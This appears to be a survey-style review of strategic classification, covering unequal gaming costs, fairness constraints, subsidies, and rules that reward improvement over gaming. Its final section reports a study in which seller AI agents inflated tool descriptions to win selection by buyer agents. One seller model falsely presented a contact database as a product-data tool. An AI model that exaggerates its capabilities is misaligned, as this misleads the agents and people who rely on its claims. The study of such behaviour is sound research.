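When gaming costs one group more than another, some qualified members of the higher-cost group give up on raising their scores, and the assessor wrongly rejects them. Suppose the running example has two groups of equal size. For group A, raising a score costs 4 per unit, as before, so members raise theirs by at most 0.25. For group B, it costs 8 per unit, so members raise theirs by at most 0.125. In both groups, true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and candidates at 0.5 or above are qualified.

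The right cutoff is 0.75 for group A and 0.625 for group B. An assessor that must use one cutoff for everyone can't classify both groups correctly. The table gives errors as shares of all candidates.

| Shared cutoff | Unqualified members of A accepted | Qualified members of B rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625 | 6.25% | 0% | 6.25% |
| 0.65 | 5% | 1.25% | 6.25% |
| 0.70 | 2.5% | 3.75% | 6.25% |
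| 0.75 | 0% | 6.25% | 6.25% |

Moving the cutoff between 0.625 and 0.75 shifts errors between the groups without changing the total. At 0.75, the assessor rejects a quarter of group B's qualified members. Cutoffs outside this range produce more total errors, 8.75% at 0.6 and 11.25% at 0.8.

### Why the errors favour the same group

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) proves that this pattern is general. One of its examples is the SAT, an American college admission test. Richer families can more easily afford preparation courses, which teach tricks for raising the score without making students better prepared for college.

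In their model, raising a score from x to y costs c_A(y) − c_A(x) in group A and c_B(y) − c_B(x) in group B, and no increase costs less for group B. The model can assign group B a higher cost even when both groups pay the same fee, because the fee is a greater sacrifice for a poorer family. Members of group B may also be qualified at a lower score, because past disadvantage can make their scores understate their ability. The assessor knows all of this but has to publish one rule for both groups.

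If a group qualifies at a score of τ, the right cutoff for that group alone is the highest score that a candidate at τ would pay to reach:

σ = c⁻¹(c(τ) + 1).

In the running example, a score of 0.5 corresponds to 2 on group A's cost scale. Adding the value of acceptance, which is 1, gives 3, or a score of 0.75. For group B, a score of 0.5 corresponds to 4, and adding 1 gives 5, or a score of 0.625.

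Hu and colleagues show that group B's right cutoff, σ_B, is never above group A's, σ_A. If the assessor sets a cutoff below σ_B, raising it to σ_B keeps out unqualified candidates without excluding any qualified ones. If the assessor sets one above σ_A, lowering it to σ_A lets in qualified candidates without admitting any unqualified ones. The best cutoff therefore lies between σ_B and σ_A, however the assessor weighs wrong acceptances against wrong rejections. In that range, the assessor can only make mistakes by accepting unqualified members of group A or rejecting qualified members of group B. The same holds when candidates are judged on several features, if costs are linear.

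The assessor then chooses a cutoff within the range based on how bad it considers each type of error. In the running example, an assessor that considers wrong acceptances and wrong rejections equally bad has no preference among these cutoffs. But if a wrong acceptance is even slightly worse for it, as for a lender that loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan, it chooses 0.75 and all the errors fall on group B.

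The shape of the costs can matter too. Suppose each extra point costs less than the one before, and group B's costs are a fixed multiple of group A's. Both groups can then move further near a high cutoff, but the difference between them also grows, so an assessor that weighs both errors equally chooses σ_B. If each extra point costs more than the one before, it chooses σ_A. (This result assumes equal group sizes and evenly spread scores.)

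### Why more data do not help

In 2016, Hardt and colleagues proved that, under separable costs, an assessor with enough past cases can get arbitrarily close to the best achievable accuracy. Their proof assumes that everyone has the same cost function, so two candidates with the same true features can reach the same shown features. This no longer holds when costs depend on the group. At a cutoff of 0.7, candidates need a true score of at least 0.45 to get in if they are in group A, and at least 0.575 if they are in group B.

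Hu and colleagues conclude that the guarantee fails when groups have different manipulation costs, even if both groups qualify at the same score. In the running example, no shared cutoff is more than 93.75% accurate, even for an assessor that knows every cost and every true score in its records. Hidden differences in gaming ability similarly reduced accuracy in Frankel and Kartik's model, but in Hu and colleagues' model the assessor may know a candidate's group and still be unable to use that knowledge.

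### How a subsidy can hurt the people who receive it

An assessor could try to close the gap by paying part of group B's manipulation costs. Hu and colleagues prove that this can leave both groups worse off. The running example shows how, if the assessor starts with a cutoff of 0.625 and offers to pay half of group B's costs:

1. Group B now pays only 4 per unit, so its members will move by up to 0.25.
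2. At the old cutoff, unqualified members of group B with true scores of 0.375 or more would get in, so the assessor raises the cutoff to 0.75.
3. Both groups now face the same cost per unit, and the new cutoff classifies everyone correctly.
4. Members of group B pay half as much per unit but have further to go. A candidate at 0.6 used to pay 0.2 and now pays 0.6. One at 0.7 used to pay nothing and now pays 0.2. Nobody in the group pays less than before.
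5. Members of group A face the higher cutoff without a subsidy. The unqualified ones who used to get in no longer do, and many of the others pay more.

The assessor spends an average of 0.0625 per candidate and avoids errors on 6.25% of candidates, so it gains if it would rather spend one unit than make one wrong decision. If the cutoff had started at 0.75, the assessor would not have needed to raise it, and the same subsidy would have helped group B.

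In Hu and colleagues' example, the cost scale is 8√x + x for group A and 12√x for group B. Group A qualifies at a score of 0.4 and group B at 0.3. The groups are equally large, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each wrong decision counts as a loss of 1, and each unit of subsidy as a loss of 0.75. If the assessor may offer a subsidy, it does best by paying about 44% of group B's costs.

| | Without subsidy | With subsidy |
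|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | 0.398 | 0.546 |
| Unqualified members of A who get in | True scores from 0.272 to 0.4 | None |
| Qualified members of B who are kept out | None | True scores from 0.3 to 0.348 |
| Cost of acceptance for a member of B at 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Cost of acceptance for a member of B at 0.4 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Cost of acceptance for a member of A at 0.45 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Assessor's average loss, including the subsidy | 0.064 | 0.052 |

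Only the assessor gains from the subsidy, and some candidates in both groups lose. Hu and colleagues found further cases of this with linear costs, including some in which the assessor considers a wrong rejection twice as bad as a wrong acceptance. They also show that the assessor and both groups may all prefer a world in which nobody can manipulate.

An assessor can prevent the paradox by promising not to become stricter when it offers the subsidy. In the running example, keeping the cutoff at 0.625 would benefit group B but double the error rate to 12.5%, so an assessor that cares only about accuracy has no reason to make that promise.

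### Separate cutoffs and their limits

With a cutoff of 0.75 for group A and 0.625 for group B, the assessor in the running example makes no errors and needs no subsidy. The social burden is then 0.25 in group A and 0.125 in group B.

The law often prevents an assessor from applying different rules to different groups. Hu and colleagues write that an assessor can do so in very few cases, especially if the group is legally protected. *Unfairness Despite Awareness* (Estornell, Das and colleagues, 2021) describes the explicit use of protected categories in decisions as often illegal, and therefore studies algorithms that may use group membership during training but not when they decide about a candidate. Neither paper analyses a particular statute, so an assessor would have to check the rules for its own country and type of decision.

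Separate cutoffs also correct only for differences between groups. In the Kenyan experiment, people's ability to game varied widely for reasons the researchers mostly couldn't observe, and a group label would not capture that variation.

*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) shows that a fairness constraint that lowers the cutoff for the disadvantaged group and raises it for the advantaged group can, under certain conditions, give the disadvantaged group less incentive to improve and the advantaged group more.

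### When gaming reverses a fairness constraint

A fairness constraint limits how differently a rule may treat groups. Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates across groups. Equal opportunity requires this only among the qualified, while equalized odds requires it both among the qualified and among the unqualified. An assessor that can't use separate cutoffs can still look for a shared rule with a smaller gap between groups.

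Estornell and colleagues show that gaming can make a rule designed to be fair across groups less fair than an ordinary one, even if manipulation costs everyone the same. Suppose the advantaged group's true scores are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and the disadvantaged group's between 0 and 1. Candidates are qualified at 0.6 or above, so an assessor that ignores gaming and cares only about accuracy sets its cutoff there, accepting 80% of the advantaged group and 40% of the other. To reduce the gap to 30 percentage points, the assessor raises the cutoff to 0.7. Lowering it to 0.3 would also work but would cause more errors. Candidates then raise their scores by up to 0.25.

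| Rule | Cutoff | Gap without gaming | Lowest true score that gets in with gaming | Gap with gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.6 | 40 points | 0.35 | 35 points |
| Fairness-constrained | 0.7 | 30 points | 0.45 | 45 points |

The stricter cutoff narrows the gap by rejecting people just below it, most of whom belong to the advantaged group. But those people are close enough to the cutoff to gain acceptance by gaming. For rules with a single cutoff, Estornell and colleagues prove under fairly mild conditions that such a reversal can occur if and only if the fair rule is stricter than the ordinary one. It occurs only for a certain range of gaming ability. If everyone could reach either cutoff, for instance, both rules would accept everyone, leaving no gap.

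The fair rule's strictness can also make it more accurate once people game it, as it does here. Neither rule in the table anticipates gaming. An assessor that expected it could publish a cutoff of 0.95 and keep the gap at 30 points, but qualified candidates would then have to spend more.

The researchers tested this on data about criminal reoffending, law students' bar exam results and crime rates in American communities, with groups defined by race. They trained three common types of classifier, used two existing methods to make them fair, then simulated the gaming. Reversals were common in the law school and community data for every combination of classifier, method and fairness measure. They were infrequent in the reoffending data when the classifiers used all the features, partly because the most predictive features were less closely connected with race.

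### Equal acceptance rates with unequal costs

Groups with equal acceptance rates can still bear different burdens, as the previous section showed for qualified candidates. Keswani and Celis (2022), in *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification*, work out the difference for groups with separate cutoffs. If costs are linear and the rule rejects the same share P of both groups on their true features, the gap in burden is

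P × (k_B·d_B − k_A·d_A).

Here k is a group's cost per unit and d is the average distance between its rejected members and its cutoff. This formula averages the burden over all candidates, but Keswani and Celis also consider a version limited to qualified ones. In the running example, a cutoff of 0.5 applied to true scores rejects half of each group, and the rejected candidates are 0.25 below it on average. Reaching the cutoff would cost them an average of 1 in group A and 2 in group B.

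Keswani and Celis tested this on the credit scores that Milli and colleagues used, limited to about 116,000 white and 16,000 Black borrowers. They assumed that gaining a point is equally hard for everyone and tried every pair of cutoffs from 1 to 100. Among the pairs with nearly equal acceptance rates, Black borrowers needed between 12 fewer and 30 more points than white borrowers, on average. With their constraint on the burden gap, the most accurate pair was 86% accurate, compared with 88% without it.

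In their second test, Keswani and Celis used 2019 census survey data on about 251,000 Californians to predict who earned more than $50,000. People could change their occupation, class of worker and weekly hours. Keswani and Celis assumed that every change costs Black people twice as much, so the size of the gaps depends on that assumption.

| Training goal | Black acceptance rate minus white rate | Extra burden on Black people |
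|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | −0.11 | 2.23 |
| Equal acceptance rates | 0.01 | 1.12 |
| Equal burden | 0.24 | 0.04 |

Equalizing acceptance rates removed only about half of the burden gap. Removing nearly all of it lowered accuracy from 84% to 82% and made the acceptance rate for Black people 24 percentage points higher than for white people. This method did not achieve both equal acceptance rates and equal burdens, so an assessor has to choose between them.

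One objection is that lower barriers make gaming easier. Keswani and Celis accept this but argue that unreliable features don't justify making manipulation harder for one group than another. They also see manipulation as a way for people to correct unfair decisions. Black activists, for example, reword harmless social media posts that moderation software would otherwise flag. The rewording deceives nobody, but it takes time that other users don't have to spend.

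### Random cutoffs

Individual fairness compares people instead of groups and requires an assessor to treat similar people similarly. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (Zuo and Khalili, 2026) defines it as a limit on how much the chance of acceptance may change per unit of difference between two people. A fixed cutoff breaks any such limit. With a cutoff of 0.75 in the running example, a member of group A is accepted at 0.501 but not at 0.499, and the same jump occurs between any two members on opposite sides of 0.5, however close together they are.

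Their solution is to draw the cutoff at random and let candidates respond to the one drawn. If no narrow range of cutoffs is too likely, the chance of acceptance changes gradually with the true score. The algorithm divides the possible cutoffs into small intervals, estimates the error rate for each, and finds the most accurate set of probabilities within a limit on how fast the chance of acceptance may rise. If that limit is 4 percentage points per 0.01 of score, the best choice for group A alone is to draw the cutoff uniformly between 0.625 and 0.875, which is 93.75% accurate.

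Zuo and Khalili tested the method on 5,000 simulated borrowers, based on the credit score distributions of Black and white Americans, and on the records of 18,692 law students, where the task was to predict who would pass the bar exam. The F1 score in the table measures accuracy, taking into account both false positives and false negatives, and its best value is 1.

| Data and rule | Steepest change in chance of acceptance | F1 score | Gap in acceptance rates by race |
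|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scores, fixed cutoff | 4.42 | 0.986 | 0.355 |
| Credit scores, loosest random rule | 1.00 | 0.986 | 0.356 |
| Credit scores, strictest random rule | 0.10 | 0.975 | 0.355 |
| Law students, fixed cutoff | 3.16 | 0.680 | 0.443 |
| Law students, loosest random rule | 0.56 | 0.587 | 0.476 |
| Law students, strictest random rule | 0.175 | 0.545 | 0.350 |

Individual fairness reduced accuracy slightly on the credit data but a lot on the law school data, and it did not reliably narrow the gap between groups. When Zuo and Khalili added a limit on that gap, they needed a separate random rule for each group. On the credit data, these rules reduced the gap to 0.05 with an F1 score of 0.756, while the best pair of fixed cutoffs had a gap of 0.115 and an F1 score of 0.857.

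A random cutoff can't remove the advantage of the group that can game more easily if candidates see the cutoff before they respond. Suppose the assessor in the running example draws one cutoff for both groups, uniformly between 0.5625 and 0.8125. A candidate with a true score of 0.5 then has a 75% chance of getting in if they belong to group A and a 25% chance if they belong to group B.

The gradual rule described earlier, which raises the chance of acceptance steadily between scores of 0.375 and 0.625, does better here. Group A would gain nothing on net by gaming and group B would lose, so nobody games, and candidates with equal true scores have equal chances of acceptance. The rule is also as accurate as the best shared cutoff.

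Individual fairness can also create an opportunity for gaming. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) points out that if similar people can expect similar decisions, a candidate can look for someone similar whom the assessor accepted and imitate that person.

### Publishing a list of possible fairness rules

An assessor that uses separate cutoffs also has to decide whether to reveal them. *Partial Fairness Awareness* describes problems with both choices. Advantaged candidates can game a published fairness rule and may reverse its effect, but an assessor that keeps the rule secret will reject some qualified candidates who would have met a cutoff they knew about.

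In the running example, suppose the assessor secretly uses a cutoff of 0.75 for group A and 0.625 for group B, while everyone believes in a shared cutoff of 0.7. Qualified members of group A who start below 0.75 stop short of their real cutoff, so the assessor rejects them all. In group B, candidates between 0.5 and 0.575 think they can't reach the cutoff and don't try, while many others raise their scores more than they need to. The assessor misclassifies 16.25% of all candidates, but would misclassify none if it published both cutoffs.

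The proposed compromise is to publish a list of possible fairness rules without revealing which one applies. The list might contain demographic parity, equalized odds, predictive parity (an accepted candidate is equally likely to be qualified in every group) and no constraint at all. A candidate first gives each option a probability of 25%, then chooses the features with the highest expected net benefit and updates the probabilities after each decision. Suppose the assessor accepts an application that had an 80% chance of acceptance under demographic parity and a 40% chance under each of the other options. By Bayes' rule, the probability of demographic parity rises from 25% to 40%. The method also has a setting that makes candidates learn more slowly than Bayes' rule implies.

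*Partial Fairness Awareness* simulates up to 40 rounds of applications using data on credit card defaults, personal income and diabetes, with gender as the group, and artificial data on mobile payments. On all four datasets, the gap in acceptance rates between groups was smaller under a partly hidden rule than under a fully public one, and qualified candidates were often accepted at the same rate or a higher one. The paper also reports the smallest gap in equalized odds under the partly hidden rule.

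The benefit may be temporary, though. The paper proves that candidates eventually identify the true rule if their feedback lets them distinguish it from the others, and they should then behave as if the assessor had published it. In a test of different learning speeds, the gap in acceptance rates rose between rounds 5 and 40 at every speed, from 0.170 to 0.188 at the slowest and from 0.182 to 0.196 at the fastest. Over the same rounds, the measure of qualified candidates accepted rose from 0.545 to 0.573 at the slowest speed and from 0.561 to 0.597 at the fastest.

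The method also depends on candidates applying many times, which a credit card customer might do but a college applicant usually can't. Its proofs assume a higher cutoff for the advantaged group, so it doesn't avoid the legal limits on separate cutoffs.

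## How can a rule reward improvement instead of gaming?

In most of the models so far, every response to a rule is waste. Suppose instead that candidates in the running example raise their scores by studying, at the same cost of 4 per unit, so that someone who goes from 0.4 to 0.5 really becomes qualified.

| Cutoff | Wrong decisions if candidates game | Wrong decisions if candidates study | Share qualified after studying |
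|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 15% | 0% | 65% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

All three cutoffs are now perfectly accurate, but the gaming-resistant cutoff of 0.75 has a new drawback. Candidates between 0.25 and 0.5, who would study and become qualified under a cutoff of 0.5, do nothing, and the only people who study are already qualified.

If candidates can either study or cheat, and cheating raises the score with less effort, they all cheat. No cutoff on a single score can change that, because the assessor sees the same score either way.

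### A student who can study or cheat

A second feature can help a rule reward improvement, even if it is just as easy to fake as the first. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) considers a student with a fixed number of hours for a course that has a test and homework. Studying raises both marks. Cheating on the test raises only the test mark, and copying answers from the internet raises only the homework mark. The teacher sees the two marks and chooses how much each counts towards the grade.

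Let s₁ and s₂ be what an hour of study contributes to the test and the homework, c₁ what an hour of cheating contributes to the test, and c₂ what an hour of copying contributes to the homework. Some choice of weights makes it best for the student to spend every hour studying exactly when

s₁/c₁ + s₂/c₂ ≥ 1.

The first fraction is the time the student would have to spend cheating to gain as much on the test as from an hour of study, and the second is the equivalent for copying. The condition is therefore met when replacing an hour of study with shortcuts takes at least an hour.

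Suppose an hour of study adds 2 to each mark, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 to only one mark. Matching an hour of study then takes 80 minutes of shortcuts, 40 of cheating and 40 of copying. If marks rise in proportion to effort and each counts for half of the grade, an hour of study adds 2 points to the grade and an hour of either shortcut adds 1.5. Studying remains the best choice as long as the test's weight is between a third and two thirds. If only the test counted, the student would cheat. If an hour of study added just 1 to each mark, the shortcuts would match it in 40 minutes, and no grading scheme could make studying worthwhile.

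Kleinberg and Raghavan extend this to any number of activities and features. They calculate the least effort that could replace one unit of the desired effort without lowering any feature. If it is less than one unit, no rule under which higher features never hurt a candidate can induce the desired effort. Otherwise a weighted sum of the features can induce it, so a more complicated rule has no advantage. An efficient algorithm finds the weights, although choosing the best of many mixtures of effort can be NP-hard. A review site could use the same idea by ranking restaurants on both ratings and visits. Better food raises both, but a dishonest owner has to buy fake reviews and fake visits separately.

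In this model, every hour of effort is equally burdensome to the student, and an hour of shortcuts can raise every feature more than an hour of honest work. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to pass/fail decisions, more general measures of how burdensome effort is, and candidates who don't fully know the rule. The original model also assumes that the teacher knows how much each activity contributes to each mark.

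### Why the designer has to know what causes what

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, argue that a designer needs this causal knowledge. Their example is a software company that considers applicants' contributions to open-source projects. Contributing may make people better programmers, or better programmers may simply contribute more. Past data can fit both explanations equally well, but rewarding contributions improves applicants' skill only if the first is true. The paper measures a rule's improvement as the average change in the true label after candidates respond to it, and classifies the rule as encouraging gaming if that change is zero or negative.

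The main theorem shows that anyone who could always design rules for improvement could also work out the direction of cause and effect. To see how, add a coding-test score to the example, and suppose the data show that skill is directly linked to both contributions and the test score. Three causal graphs can produce the same correlations:

- contributions → skill → test score
- contributions ← skill ← test score
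- contributions ← skill → test score

Given the data, a label to improve and how difficult each change is for candidates, a designer who could solve any incentive problem would either supply a rule that raises the label on average or report that none exists. We could ask this designer for a rule that improves skill when candidates can freely change their contributions but nothing else, and then for one when they can change only their test scores.

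| True causal graph | Only contributions can change | Only the test score can change |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions → skill → test score | A rule exists | No rule exists |
| Contributions ← skill ← test score | No rule exists | A rule exists |
| Contributions ← skill → test score | No rule exists | No rule exists |

Each causal graph gives a different pair of answers. If contributions cause skill, the designer can accept only people who contribute the amount that raises their skill, and they comply because it takes them no effort. If skill causes contributions, changing contributions doesn't affect skill. In a larger graph, one question per link is enough to determine which way every arrow points.

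The proof assumes that the graph has no loops, that the unmodelled influences on each variable are independent, and that one already knows which variables are directly linked. It also assumes that candidates respond at least approximately optimally and that, wherever one variable causes another, some change in the cause raises the effect on average. This last assumption can fail if, for example, contributing helps some programmers and harms others equally, and nothing in the data distinguishes the two groups. Contributing would then affect skill, but no rule could raise average skill.

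Past data alone generally can't show which variables cause which, so a designer who always succeeds must have learned about causes in some other way, such as by experiment. The theorem doesn't show that learning this is hard. It also concerns a designer who can handle every label and cost function, whereas a teacher may only need to know that studying works. Miller and colleagues similarly prove that an assessor needs causal knowledge to construct the outcome-monotonic costs used in the theorem on social burden.

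### Learning causes from the responses

The way candidates respond to a rule can provide the experiment needed to tell causal features from proxies. In Podimata's terms, a feature is causal if changing it changes the true label, and a proxy if it doesn't. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2020) shows how an assessor can tell them apart by retraining. In the paper's example, a university's records show that both high-school grades and the make of the parents' car predict success, although only grades affect it.

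Suppose each applicant's grade and car have always had the same score on a common scale, and later success equals the grade. A formula that weights each by one half then fits the records as well as one that uses grades alone. Once the university publishes the half-and-half formula, an applicant who scores 0.4 on both features rents a better car, which raises the car score to 0.8. The formula now predicts 0.6, but the applicant's later success is still 0.4. Only a weight of one on grades and zero on cars fits both the old and the new data, so retraining removes the car from the formula.

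Retraining can reveal a feature's true effect only if somebody changes that feature, so it can get stuck on a poor formula. Suppose one feature has a true effect of 1 and another an effect of 2, every applicant starts at zero on both, and the first formula gives more weight to the weaker one. If both are equally hard to change, all applicants raise only the weaker feature. The assessor learns that feature's effect correctly but has no data on the other. If it then chooses the smallest weights that fit the data, it gives the stronger feature a weight of zero, and nobody ever raises it.

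Bechavod and colleagues solve this by having the assessor choose from the formulas that fit equally well one that puts a large weight on something untried. The error in the estimated weights then shrinks at a rate of about d√(d log d / T), where T is the number of candidates and d is the number of features. The method doesn't require honest effort to be easy, and the assessor doesn't need to know how much effort each change takes. But some candidates will spend money on useless features while the assessor learns, and the proof assumes a linear relationship in which changing one feature doesn't affect the others.

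The changes also have to be real. If applicants faked their grades instead of earning them, their success would not rise, and the university might wrongly conclude that grades have no effect.

### When a proxy is still worth using

A rule that relies entirely on a proxy, with no causal features, can still induce improvement if the easiest way to raise the proxy involves changing something causal. In an example from Miller and colleagues' paper, one can think of the causal feature as practice and the proxy as a test score. With suitable parameters, raising the score by 1 on its own takes 0.625 units of effort, but raising it by 1 while also practising 0.5 more takes only 0.5. Candidates who want a higher score therefore practise, and their skill rises by 0.5. If practice instead made the score harder to raise, the same rule would lead them to practise less.

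The case for causal features is strongest when candidates are willing to change a lot. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender who sees applicants' income, which affects repayment, and their education, which is related to repayment only through unobserved social background. Suppose income is measured on a scale where nobody below 0.4 repays and everybody at 0.6 or above does. In between, repayment depends on background.

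A lender can avoid all errors by ignoring education and setting an income cutoff of 0.6. If applicants will raise their income by up to 0.2, everyone in the uncertain range moves to 0.6 and repays. If they will raise it by more, some poorer applicants also reach 0.6 and repay. A rule that also rewarded education would approve some applicants who had not raised their income enough to repay.

The zero-error result holds only if the uncertain range is limited and applicants can leave it. If applicants would raise their income by only 0.1, those with incomes between 0.4 and 0.5 would stay where they are, and the lender would wrongly reject the ones who would have repaid. Education would then be useful as a clue to their background. In simulations, the best linear rule gave the proxy less weight as candidates became willing to move further, and eventually gave it none.

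A proxy can also remain useful when background affects the chance of repayment at every income, so that no cutoff removes the uncertainty. For that case, Góis and colleagues compare rules trained on data from before anyone responded, using cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident mistakes most. The loss has a fixed upper limit, however far candidates move, if the rule uses only causal features, but no limit if it uses every feature, because candidates can make the old correlations as misleading as they like. But the causal rule ignores the proxy's information about background, so it can do worse when candidates change little. We can also conclude little from this comparison about an assessor who trains on data from after the response.

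The same paper qualifies the finding that gaming-resistant rules make candidates worse off. When the assessor anticipates their responses, candidates as a group lose if they care only about acceptance. But they can gain if being wrongly accepted harms them enough afterwards, as it can harm borrowers who default, because some candidates then switch from gaming to improvement.

Here the cost depends on how far a candidate moves, so changing a causal feature costs no more than changing a proxy by the same amount. The model also assumes that nobody can fake a causal feature, which is doubtful for reported income.

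### When the same score can be real or fake

*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a candidate who moves to new features has the same chance of being qualified as people who had those features originally, so it doesn't sort features into causal features and proxies. It also treats each feature as equally hard to change through honest effort or gaming. An assessor can estimate the chances of being qualified from old records, but the method assumes, without testing, that changing the features changes whether a candidate is qualified. Applied to the school that counted books, it would imply that buying books makes a child a better student.

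For a single score, the paper places the best cutoff between the naive one and the gaming-resistant one. Suppose scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, candidates will raise their scores by up to 0.25, and the chance of being qualified is the square root of the raised score. The naive cutoff of 0.25 then gives 29.2% errors, the gaming-resistant cutoff of 0.5 gives 22.6%, and the best cutoff, about 0.48, gives 22.5%. The paper likewise finds that the gaming-resistant rule is a better substitute for the best rule than the naive one is.

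This ordering seems to hold only if the chance of being qualified rises fairly gradually with the score. If the chance were just above 50% for scores from 0.5 to 0.76 and nearly 100% from 0.77, almost everyone who raised their score to meet a cutoff of 0.77 would become qualified, and that cutoff would beat the gaming-resistant one of 0.75.

In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, Alhanouti and Naghizadeh model candidates who can manipulate, improve or do nothing. Improvement takes at least as much effort as manipulation, but it tends to raise the score by more and always makes the candidate qualified. The size of the increase depends partly on luck.

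Suppose acceptance is worth 1. Cheating costs 0.1 and raises a score by a random amount between 0 and 0.2, while studying costs 0.4 and raises it by a random amount between 0 and 0.5. Candidates less than 0.1 below the cutoff do best by cheating, those between 0.1 and 0.3 below it do best by studying, and those further below do best by doing neither.

A stricter cutoff can therefore lead some candidates to study instead of cheating. With a cutoff of 0.5, an unqualified candidate at 0.45 cheats and has a 75% chance of getting in. With a cutoff of 0.6, the same candidate studies, becomes qualified and has a 70% chance of getting in. A qualified candidate at 0.55 now cheats, but this doesn't hurt the firm, which wants to accept that candidate anyway. With a cutoff of 0.8, the unqualified candidate gives up.

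Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find this pattern more generally. A firm that anticipates how candidates will respond becomes stricter for its own benefit, which leads unqualified candidates to improve, although qualified ones can still manipulate. In simulations based on American credit scores, such a firm could also meet fairness constraints without weakening the disadvantaged group's incentive to improve. The result depends on honest effort being harder than cheating but also more effective. If cheating raised scores just as much, nobody would study for a single test, because cheating would be easier.

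### Tests that build on each other

Repeated tests can make honest effort worthwhile even when faking costs less, because skill carries over to later tests and a faked score doesn't. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) models a candidate moving through a series of levels with rising standards and rewards. After each test, the assessor promotes the candidate, relegates them or leaves them where they are. A unit of real skill costs c⁺ and a unit of faking costs a smaller amount, c⁻, but both raise the shown score equally. A share γ of the candidate's skill survives until the next test, and the candidate values a benefit one period later at β times its present value.

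Suppose a unit of skill costs 10, a unit of faking costs 4, γ is 0.8 and β is 0.9. A candidate who buys a unit of skill now still has 0.8 of it at the next test and doesn't have to buy that part again. The saving is 8, worth 7.2 today, so the effective cost of skill is only 2.8. In general it is

(1 − βγ)c⁺.

If this effective cost is more than c⁻, the candidate never improves, whatever standards the assessor sets. With γ at 0.5, for example, the effective cost would be 5.5, so faking at 4 would always be the better choice.

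Even when the effective cost of skill is below the cost of faking, honest effort depends on where the standards are set. Huang and colleagues assume that reaching a higher level also boosts skill, as when a teacher pays more attention to a student who did well. If the standard is so low that this boost more than replaces the skill candidates lose between tests, they may fake part or all of the gap and rely on the boost. If the standard is very high, maintaining the skill costs too much, so candidates fake the score when it is within reach and otherwise give up. Between these extremes, candidates who are already close to the standard work honestly. Huang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a well-chosen series of standards can lead candidates to arbitrarily high levels through honest effort alone, without audits or subsidies.

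*Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) studies a related model in which promotion is partly random and there is no boost. It compares candidates who never game with candidates who never improve, assuming both look only one test ahead. Each unit of honest effort is again harder than a unit of gaming. If standards rise in small enough steps, the honest candidates can still do better in the long run, but under other standards the candidates who game do better, and completely unqualified people reach very high levels. Small steps would help less with material that candidates forget soon after each test, because they would have to relearn most of it.

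## Do AI agents game the assessments that other agents make of them?

An AI agent delegating a task usually can't inspect the candidates. It may have to rely on a tool's description, another agent's stated confidence or a published test score, any of which may be inflated. Inflation can have causes other than gaming by the candidate itself. The candidate's developer may have tested many versions and published only the best score, or training may have left the candidate overconfident even when confidence brings no reward. The clearest sign of gaming by the candidate is that it exaggerates more when exaggeration is rewarded, with no change in its information about its own ability.

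### Tool descriptions

In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a market in which AI agents sell real data tools to other AI agents. The tools came from Apify, an online software store. Ten competed to supply data about Amazon products, and ten to supply data about Instagram accounts. The researchers ran each tool on 30 products or accounts and recorded which of 12 fields it returned, such as the price or the follower count. This told them which tools could answer each of 360 questions per platform.

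A buyer agent received one question and picked one tool, using only descriptions of up to 300 characters. The tools had random names and appeared in a new random order each time. The buyers were two coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5 and Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol. Each tool also had a seller agent, which saw a real output record from its own tool, all current descriptions and the number of times buyers had picked each tool in the previous round. The seller's instructions were to get its tool selected more often, with no mention of honesty and no suggestion to exaggerate. The first round used the vendors' own descriptions, and the sellers could rewrite their tools' descriptions before each of the next 19 rounds.

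Tang and colleagues tested five seller models with both buyers on both platforms, for a total of 20 markets. In every market, the sellers ended up claiming more fields than the vendors had. Under every model, the new claims included fields that the tools returned for fewer than half of the products or accounts. On Amazon, the average number of these overclaims rose from 0.4 in the vendors' descriptions to between 0.9 and 1.6 under four of the seller models and to 5.6 under Gemini 3.8 Flash. The table shows the effect on Amazon buyers in the last five rounds.

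| Who wrote the descriptions | Choices going to the most capable tool | Questions answered, Claude Code buying | Questions answered, Codex buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendors | 63% | 87–88% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 93% | 83% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 94% | 89% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21% | 90% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 31% | 29% |

Buyers choosing at random would have answered 28% of the questions, and perfect choices would have answered 98%. When four of the models acted as sellers, exaggeration mostly hurt the seller of the best tool, because buyers switched to other capable tools. Longer lists of fields often even helped buyers match a tool to a question. But the Gemini 3.8 Flash sellers copied the most popular descriptions until all ten descriptions were nearly alike. Buyers then chose the first tool listed for 61–79% of the questions,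 and because the order was random, those choices were effectively random too. Between a quarter and two fifths of the questions went to tools that could answer almost nothing. On Instagram, the success rate with these sellers fell from 74–80% to 40%.

One of the Amazon tools was a database of merchants' contact details that couldn't answer any of the questions. In one market, its Gemini 3.8 Flash seller began to describe it as a tool for collecting product data, and the tool won up to 53 of the 360 choices in a round. The seller twice went back to describing it as a contact database, and each time buyers stopped choosing it until the seller described it as a product data tool again.

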